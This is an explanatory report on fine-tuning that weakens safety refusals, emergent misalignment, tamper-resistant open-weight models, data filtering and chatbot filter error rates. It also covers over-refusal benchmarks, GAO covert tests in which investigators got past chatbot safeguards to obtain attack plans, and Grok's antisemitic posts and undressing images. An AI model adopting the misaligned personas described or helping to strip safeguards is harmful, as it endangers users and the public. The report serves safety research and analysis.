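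The other experiments are more convincing. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen the most safe answers behaved best at first but deteriorated fastest, before the decline levelled off. The same thing happened when the researchers taught models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, or the reverse, so the effect isn't specific to safety. The decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

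These tests used new data that directly opposed the old, so they don't explain why harmless data also weakens refusals. Dataset size alone can't explain it either, because Cao and colleagues used the same number of examples from each dataset, yet Alpaca weakened refusals far more than maths problems did. The account based on opening words explains this difference better, since helpful answers to everyday instructions start much as helpful answers to harmful instructions would. Elasticity may still help explain why a small dataset is enough to weaken refusals.

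### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has little to do with the training data. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without disclosing them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence to make quick money. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley, Tan and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

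A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse harmful requests. In a later version of their paper, published in Nature, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests but misbehaved in various other ways. Those trained to comply did so without the same broad misbehaviour. A developer who counts only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

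The leading explanation is that the model takes on a character. During pretraining, it learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains, and when it is later trained on bad advice, imitating a villain helps it predict the next answer. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that models became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect advice in several fields, but not after training on correct advice in the same fields. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of activations linked to such a character in a model that had not yet been fine-tuned. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases.

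This does not explain why a model becomes generally nasty instead of only learning to write bad code. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, an ICLR 2026 paper, argues that general nastiness is a more stable solution and more efficient for the model to learn. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict this effect, which is called emergent misalignment.

Researchers disagree about how common this kind of misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mostly in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. But all four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) became misaligned after training on each of three datasets of bad advice. One of them had seen extra pretraining text about well-behaved AI, which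 gave it no real protection. If fine-tuned models simply returned to the behavior they learned in pretraining, as elasticity suggests, one might expect that text to have helped.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies use a few dozen questions or fewer and count an answer as misaligned if another model scores it below a fixed threshold. Changing the questions, the scoring model or the threshold can change the measured rate of misalignment. Their test uses 3,202 items and measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and abusive language. They found that two models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

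This definition of emergent misalignment also excludes behaviour that the training data directly taught, so a chatbot trained to insult people does not meet it just by insulting them. It would have to do something else, such as lie or give dangerous advice.

### Does training for crude humour have other effects?

The closest test comes from *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a user called megasilverfist. The user fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 factual answers that another model had rewritten with swear words, and a second copy on polite answers. Both copies then answered the open-ended questions from the original emergent misalignment study.

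The automatic judge gave many of the swearing model's answers very poor scores, but it was biased against swearing even when told to ignore it. Megasilverfist read the 75 worst-rated answers and found only 10 clearly malicious, compared with none from the polite copy. Most of the others were gruff, cheeky or a little incoherent. The model seemed to have taken on the persona of someone who swears a lot, and even its harmful answers sounded more like an ordinary unpleasant person than a cartoon villain. A follow-up, *megasilverfist's shortform*, reported that training on profanity and on other kinds of data shifts a model's activations in distinct directions.

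Training on toilet humour gave a similar result. For *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) trained GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 200 harmless answers that mentioned excrement wherever possible. The model was then asked eight unrelated questions 200 times each, and it occasionally suggested mixing household cleaning products or said it wanted to hack government systems. A copy trained on normal answers to the same questions produced fewer harmful replies. Owain Evans, who co-wrote the original study, commented that even harmless fine-tuning can produce misaligned answers to such questions 1% to 2% of the time. The crude answers were also harder for the model to predict at the start, with a loss of about 6 nats compared with 3 for the normal answers, so training probably changed that copy more. Bostock did the work in an afternoon, and the results are best treated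 as tentative.

Neither experiment tested whether the models still refused harmful requests, but studies of role-play did. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 versions of Llama 3 8B, each to speak as a different character. On average, the share of harmful requests they refused fell from 98.5% to 74.8%, and it fell further for more villainous characters. In a comparison using ten of the characters, the drop was smaller for two other models, from 99.0% to 88.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 99.4% to 93.1% for Gemma 2 9B. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) varied the share of villains' lines in the training data from none to half. As the share rose, the model got steadily better at imitating characters but worse on safety tests.

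Fine-tuning a safety-trained model for crude humour will therefore probably remove some of its refusals, since even training on polite instructions can do so. It seems less likely to make the model broadly malicious. In OpenAI's experiments, training on text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. When training on insecure code had misaligned a model, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment.

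This evidence is limited. Megasilverfist removed answers that were hostile to the reader or demeaned a group, so the experiment covers a helpful chatbot that swears, but not a pirate chatbot that mocks its users. Nobody seems to have trained a model on insult comedy alone and then measured both its refusals and its behaviour on unrelated questions. The swearing and toilet-humour tests used only one small model each, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggests that larger models may be more prone to emergent misalignment.

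## Can a downloadable model be made to keep its limits?

Researchers have tried two main ways to make an open-weight model keep its limits after other people change it. They train the model so that its refusals survive further training, or they leave unwanted material out of pretraining so that there is less for anyone to bring back. The first method has mostly failed in independent tests. The second looks more promising for hazardous technical knowledge, although recent results conflict, and it does little to prevent a rude tone.

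### Training refusals to survive changes

Ordinary safety training aims only to make a model behave well as it stands. To make it tamper-resistant as well, a developer can rehearse the tampering. The developer simulates a round of fine-tuning, checks how the changed model behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that the changed model would behave better. In simplified form, training tries to minimise

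L_ability(θ) + λ × L_safety(θ + Δ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and Δ for the change the simulated fine-tuning makes to them. L_ability is the loss on ordinary text, L_safety is high when the changed model gives harmful answers, and λ sets how much safety counts.

Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text produces activations unrelated to the ones it used to produce, while ordinary text produces the same activations as before. If this works, a model that starts to comply with a harmful request should still struggle to write a useful answer.

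Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences but tested them in different ways, so their claims are hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of modification, some harmless in intent and some malicious. Five were variants of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had hardened. An automated grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

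The researchers counted a changed model only if its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%. Without this cap, a model could score high on harmfulness and still be too damaged to help anyone. When the researchers looked only for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, for example, its accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the cap, every model's worst case exceeded 0.74. The unhardened Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 0.88, and one hardened variant reached 0.87. The variant with the clearest improvement lowered the worst case by 0.12, but it had lost much of its ability before anyone tampered with it. It answered about 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. Wrongly formatted answers accounted for 8 percentage points of that drop.

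Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of changes. Some helped against a much weaker form of tampering. One defence, tuned for that purpose, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against full-strength tampering, the tuned defences left scores of at least 0.82. Hardening may therefore be more useful against accidents. One of the five hardened variants averaged 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the original model.

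Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but larger size doesn't seem to protect a model, since Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 in a preliminary test. Hossain says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that today's defences "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a released model will remain safe.

Casper and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their survey of earlier work. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but in tests by other researchers, the best result was around several hundred training steps. Part of this gap may come from the difference in units, because one step usually covers several examples. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples. Several hundred steps is still a weak barrier, and the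 models that lasted longer tended to lose general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers have trained their models against too narrow a range of tampering.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals exposes whatever hazardous knowledge it has, but a model that never learned a fact has nothing to bring back.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that has some connection to weapons but is not itself dangerous. The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two keywords from a technical list. In the strictest version, the researchers deleted every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main stage of pretraining. In a milder version, a classifier checked the documents flagged in the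 final stage and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the missing biology but about as well as before on other subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected only by later training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but the same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking.

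A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on the questions when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this at first, but further training removed its protection. Filtering is therefore a weaker safeguard for a chatbot that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could look up the answer directly.

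O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 training steps is not much for someone who has the computing power and skill to do 100. They expect suitable training text to be harder to obtain. One research dataset on fairly harmless stand-in topics and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise.

### Results that complicate the picture

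OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for hazardous biology and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. OpenAI then gave gpt-oss and o4-mini, a proprietary model of similar general ability that had not had this cut, the same training to stop them refusing. After this training, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

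This contradicts O'Brien and colleagues less directly than it may seem. If 200 documents mention a fact and a developer removes half of them, the model can still learn it from the other 100. The two OpenAI models also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data. It still suggests that a modest reduction in unwanted text may achieve very little.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised a more serious challenge in October 2026 in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that changes that leave a model's outputs the same could erase or reverse the measured advantage of one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Their test lasted only 293 training steps, so it doesn't show what would happen over 10,000. But it means that slow relearning in one experiment doesn't guarantee slow relearning in general.

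In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by also training the model against the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up a fifth of the pretraining tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each finished model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

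| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The benefit grew with the model's size, and the largest model lost almost none of its ability to predict other text. But 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of that model's pretraining data. One data-centre chip running at 400 trillion operations a second would process them in about half a minute.

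Predicting the text of medical papers is also easier than knowing medicine, since a model can improve a good deal just by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style. This may be why filtering alone looks so much weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' factual tests. At the end of the extra training, the suppressed models in Glarou and Jaggi's study still did worse on medical questions than the ones that were only filtered.

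Filtering can also be more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) looks at removing single tokens, because unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed about twice as much text to relearn medicine after token filtering as after document filtering.

### Why a rude tone is harder to keep out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training text works for knowledge but not for tendencies to behave in a certain way. Precise technical facts come from a small part of the training text, and a model usually cannot work them out from the rest. A rude tone requires no such facts. Even a model that has read no swear words can learn from novels and reviews how people mock each other and what embarrasses them. To make it play a foul-mouthed pirate, someone would mainly have to teach it swear words and the habit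 of using them.

Cheruvu and colleagues showed with Llama 2 Chat that a modest dataset can do that. Llama 2's pretraining data probably included plenty of insults, so a model pretrained on cleaner data might need more examples. But insults are easy to find or write, unlike accurate instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure.

The distinction between knowledge and propensities is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on text filtered to remove harmful content in general, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Casper and colleagues likewise find that removing text about a whole field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but removing toxic text or text on a narrow scientific topic does not.

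Some developers filter crude material out of their training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists not-safe-for-work content among the things its developers removed before pretraining. This may make the released model tamer, but cleaning can also make its writing duller. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a way to clean toxic passages while keeping their meaning. The method substantially reduced toxicity in models trained on the cleaned text. But strong cleaning can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and rhetorical expression, the researchers warn, and a comedy chatbot needs all three even if it never uses a slur.

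Removing every harmful text from the training data can make a model less safe. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, therefore rewrote much of the harmful material they found on the web. A page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned the worst texts into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. Together with other measures, this reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful output from 38.8% to 8.4%, but it also made the model refuse some harmless requests.

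In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with leaving out harmful text altogether. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models, adding the rewritten text and refusals at different points. Under ordinary use, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The safest models started with safe text and received the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After harmless fine-tuning on maths problems, starting at about 20% gave the best results. Timing may not fully explain the differences, because the models also saw different amounts of rewritten text, but more rewritten text did not consistently make them safer.

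### Pretraining on 4chan to control toxicity

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added toxic text to the training data without rewriting it. They expected this to make the finished model easier to detoxify because of the way models store concepts.

A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. There are more concepts than dimensions to hold them, so some directions overlap. If toxicity overlaps with anger, for example, suppressing toxicity may also make the model worse at writing about anger. Li and colleagues measure a concept's overlap, or entanglement, as

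Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

They first tested the idea on a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. With so little room, the largest entanglement cannot be lower than

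√((12 − 4) ÷ (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

Some patterns had high entanglement when they were rare in the training data. As the researchers added more examples of them, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other patterns.

Li and colleagues then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small model designed by Ai2. Each version received the same cleaned web text, about 20 billion tokens, plus a share of 4chan posts that ranged from 0% to 25% in 5-point steps. The posts came from the dataset Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan. The researchers trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance. A run took less than 12 hours on 16 chips, which would cost under $600 at $3 per chip-hour.

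The models' writing became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose, up to 20%. More 4chan text also made the models better at recognising toxicity, and a moderate amount slightly improved their general knowledge. Simple classifiers fitted to the models' activations detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. A few parts of the 25% model distinguished toxic from harmless text especially well, which matters more for detoxification than the average gain.

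The researchers then tried to make the finished models less toxic. One method was a written instruction to be respectful. Another was steering the activations away from the toxic direction. In simplified form,

h′ = h − αv

where h is the original activation, v is the toxic direction and α is the strength of the steering. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which Cheruvu and colleagues used as well. Perspective scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for prompts from a test called ToxiGen, along with the loss on ordinary web text, which rises as language quality falls.

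| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

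Without treatment, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic than the clean model under every treatment. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its language quality fell less. Strong steering almost eliminated its toxicity but raised its loss by 0.61 nats, so it typically gave the correct next token about 54% as much probability as before (e^−0.61 ≈ 0.54).

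The advantage was smaller on another set of prompts, which earlier researchers had chosen because they tended to provoke toxic replies. There, the 10% model under medium steering (a score of 14.3 and a loss of 2.85) roughly tied with the clean model under strong steering (13.3 and 2.88).

Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. With direct preference optimisation, the best share was between 10% and 15%. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment. Their own results come from a small model, and large developers use hundreds of times as much text.

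The experiment tests how well a developer can control a model, and it doesn't show that the model would stay non-toxic after tampering. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the steering, just as they can leave out an external filter, and would then have a model more toxic than one trained on clean text. Adding toxic text to the training data therefore makes more sense for a company that offers its model only through a hosted service than for one that publishes the weights.

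A distinct direction for toxicity could be just as useful to someone who wants a rude chatbot. Steering toward toxicity should make the model ruder, and a deployer could set the strength to suit each audience. Li and colleagues tested only steering away from it. They do mention role-play as a case where leaving certain kinds of text out of training might have unintended consequences. A model that has never read an insult may be bad at recognising when the character it plays has gone too far.

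A developer who trains a model from scratch can also filter tone and knowledge separately, keeping insults in the training data while removing whole fields of hazardous science.

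## How well do the filters of mainstream chatbots work?

A mainstream chatbot's safeguards, both external filters and the model's own refusals, can fail by letting through a message that breaks the rules or by blocking one that doesn't. Making either safeguard stricter usually reduces the first kind of mistake and increases the second.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Suppose people send a chatbot 1,000,000 messages and 0.5% of them break the rules. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

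| | Messages | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rules | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 |
| Harmless | 995,000 | 9,950 | 985,050 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 14,700 | 985,300 |

The filter misses 250 violations and flags 9,950 harmless messages. Only 4,750 of its 14,700 flags, or about 32%, are correct, even though it correctly passes 99% of harmless messages. There are so many harmless messages that 1% of them outnumber all the violations.

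In general, if b is the share of messages that break the rules, t the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = bt ÷ (bt + (1 − b)f)

When the same filter flagged a message, it would be right 83% of the time on a service where 5% of messages broke the rules, but only 4.5% of the time where 0.05% did. A filter's record on one chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another with different users. Providers seldom know exactly what share of messages break their rules. Bengio and colleagues note that people have documented many cases of AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate imagery, but systematic data on how common such harms are remains limited.

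Most filters produce a score, and the provider chooses the score above which a message counts as a violation. Moving that threshold might change the results like this:

| Threshold | Violations caught | Harmless messages flagged | Violations missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 995 | 80% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 250 | 9,950 | 32% |
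| Strict | 99% | 5% | 50 | 49,750 | 9% |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one adds about 12 false alarms for each extra violation caught. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one adds 199. A better filter can catch more violations while raising fewer false alarms, but any given filter has a point beyond which making it stricter adds a great many false alarms for each extra violation caught.

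### Over-refusal

An over-refusal is a refusal of a request that the provider's policy allows. Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless questions that look dangerous. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues introduced *XSTest*, an early test of this kind. It includes 250 safe questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2 with Meta's system prompt refused 38% of them outright.

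*OR-Bench*, which Cui and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025, is much larger. It contains 80,000 harmless requests that look harmful, along with 600 harmful ones to catch models that answer everything. The researchers ranked 32 models twice, once by how many harmful requests they refused and once by how many harmless ones. The two rankings had a correlation of nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean they were identical. So most of the models that looked safest did so partly because they refused more of everything, and few developers had avoided this trade-off.

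Both tests predate the current models, and both overstate how often ordinary users are refused, because the researchers picked questions likely to provoke a refusal. Refusal rates in real conversations are far lower. In early 2025, Anthropic published results for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of artificial attempts to get around the model's limits from 86% to 4.4%, and raised refusals in a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier version had stopped almost all attempts in tests but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In January 2026, the company reported that a redesigned version refused 0.05% of real traffic.

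If nearly all of that traffic was harmless, 0.05% means about 500 false alarms per million messages, twenty times fewer than in the worked example. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, the same rate would still produce 500,000 false alarms a day. These classifiers also cover only a narrow group of subjects, which few people ask about. A microbiology student will run into them much more often than the average user, a difference that the average rate doesn't show.

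A provider can make false alarms less disruptive instead of rarer. A weaker model takes over from Claude Fable 5 on certain subjects in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic has not said how many of these sessions involved misuse. If the switch happened in 4% of all sessions and only 0.5% of all sessions involved misuse, at least seven in eight switches would have affected harmless work, but those users would still have received an answer.

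### Why edgy text is hard to judge

Instructions for making a weapon contain particular information, such as materials, quantities and steps, that is equally useful to a criminal however it is worded. But the same insult can be bullying between strangers and affection between friends. To classify it, a filter needs information about who is speaking, to whom and why, and a single message often contains none of this.

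People disagree about such cases too, which limits how accurate any filter can be. Suppose 60 of 100 people find a joke acceptable and 40 find it hateful. A filter has to allow it or block it, so at least 40 people will think the result is a mistake. If 98 of 100 agree that a text gives usable instructions for a bomb, a filter can satisfy all but two. Training a filter on more examples of the joke won't settle the disagreement about it.

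Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without contempt, are difficult to classify. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn and colleagues tested five language models on short texts built from 109 templates that use slurs for LGBTQ people in a non-derogatory way. Gender-queer annotators judged how harmful each text would be depending on who had written it, and the researchers compared the models' classifications with these judgements. The models did worst on texts that appeared to come from people the slur targets, often labelling them harmful. On these texts, no model scored above 0.24 on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

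Dialect causes similar errors. Sap and colleagues showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The classifiers had learned this bias from their training labels. Annotators called fewer of the tweets in African American English offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. Today's filters are much better at reading context, but they still learn from people's labels or other models' judgements.

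Tests in other languages point to a different weakness. De Wynter and colleagues built *RTP-LX*, a collection of toxic texts in 28 languages, which native speakers adapted and labelled so that it included local insults. The language models they tested as judges usually had acceptable accuracy, but the models' overall toxicity ratings agreed poorly with people's. The models also had trouble with harm that depends on context, such as a condescending remark with no rude words. A model can therefore score fairly well on this kind of test by counting swear words and still judge conversations poorly.

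Satire and fiction are hard to filter for a related reason. A parody of a racist speech shares most of its words with a real one, and a convincing villain has to threaten people. The context that makes them harmless may be a single sentence at the start of a long conversation, and the user may be lying about it.

This matters more for an edgy chatbot than for a mainstream one. Profanity is unusual on a homework helper, so it helps a filter detect that something has gone wrong. A foul-mouthed pirate chatbot swears in nearly every reply, so profanity doesn't help a filter distinguish the replies the deployer wants from the ones they don't. The automatic judge in megasilverfist's experiment had the same problem. The error rates that providers publish for general traffic therefore probably understate how often a filter would make mistakes on the pirate chatbot.

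### What gets through

A low miss rate per message can still be a high miss rate per person. If a filter misses 5% of forbidden requests and its misses are independent, somebody who sends 20 of them gets at least one past it with a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

This is one reason why providers watch accounts as well as messages.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested how far a persistent person could get with the four most-used chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users and randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible plans with targets and methods, each in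 under 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the head of a big-city bomb squad.

All four services refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these measures every time. So the safeguards detected the danger but still failed to withhold the information, unlike in the worked example, where the failures were missed messages.

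According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO tested each chatbot once and did not disclose which produced which plan. The results therefore can't rank the companies. They do support a rough lower limit on the danger. If the four tests were independent and each had the same chance of success p, then four successes out of four would happen with probability p⁴. This drops below 5% when p is less than

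0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

So the outcome would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about one in two. That rate applies to skilled investigators who spend hours on the task, not to a typical user or a typical message. GAO cautions that the time needed would vary with the topic and the user's experience. It also set out to learn whether the plans were viable, but a viable plan may not be much better than what the same person could have put together from other sources.

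Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok, formerly xAI) told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. Models change so quickly that the exact results may already be out of date. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans to hold a hearing on AI risks in January 2027 (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

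Ordinary users have also got past the filters. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about these subjects in the summer of 2025. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI said most of the questions concerned poisons. It banned the users but, according to the Journal, did not notify the authorities. The company says it notifies them when it finds a credible, real-world danger.

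In these cases the model's training failed, and the account monitoring worked only after the users had their answers. Pearl adds that most of the sinister help chatbots have allegedly given so far has been general advice and encouragement, and that a reliable book would often have been just as useful. This seems fair for the public cases but is less reassuring about the next few years, because a better model also gives more accurate answers when its safeguards fail.

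### Grok and the limits a company chooses

Sometimes a chatbot writes something outrageous because the company set loose limits or had no filter to check that output, rather than because a filter misjudged it. The clearest example is Grok, which replies publicly to users who mention it on X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

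xAI apologised on 12 July and published an explanation. The cause, it said, was an update to the software around the model and not the model itself. The update had brought back old instructions, one of which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put engaging replies above its other values, and to echo any hateful views already present in a thread.

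This account is plausible, because a model's context shapes its tone, as GPT-4chan's bots had shown, and Grok's context contained an instruction to match the thread and a thread full of abuse. But it leaves out some of xAI's responsibility. People at xAI had written the instructions, and a model with stronger safety training could have been rude without praising Hitler. xAI announced on 8 July that it was acting to block hate speech before Grok posted it, which implies that it had no adequate check at that stage before, although open praise of Hitler is among the easiest kinds of hate speech for a classifier to recognise.

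A much larger scandal over Grok's image limits followed a few months later, in late 2025 and early 2026. X users could reply to a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress that person, and Grok posted the result in public. The group AI Forensics studied posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

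Some of the pictures showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this figure from a sample, so the true number could be lower or higher.

Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, began investigating X on 12 January. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that measures were in place to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a narrower promise, that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where that is illegal. This limit depends on location and local law, which a classifier cannot determine from the image alone.

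The speed of the change suggests that X could have acted sooner. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, argues that the company deliberately removed Grok's guardrails or chose not to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The evidence includes a "spicy mode" marketed for Grok's image and video generator, and internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. That would be one safety worker for every 28 to 42 million of Grok's estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. X did not assess Grok in its three annual risk reports to the EU, and in one of them it rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

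Vergnolle's article is an opinion piece, and it relies partly on claims in lawsuits that no court has decided. Having a small team also doesn't prove intent. Still, ordinary filter errors don't easily explain the episode, since users made the requests openly and in plain words.

It is less clear whether the new limits worked. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit AI-generated images were still available on the service. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) was still open in mid-October, and an EU investigation was unfinished in early December.

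### OpenAI's plans for adult content

OpenAI, by contrast, promised looser limits and then went back to its existing ones. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, in line with a principle to "treat adult users like adults". He also conceded that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many others.

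The company planned to launch the feature in December 2025, postponed it to early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, gives several reasons. Engineers struggled to get a model that had learned to avoid sexual content to write it reliably. When they trained on data that included such content, the model also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some staff did not think the work fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors saw little profit and a large risk to its reputation.

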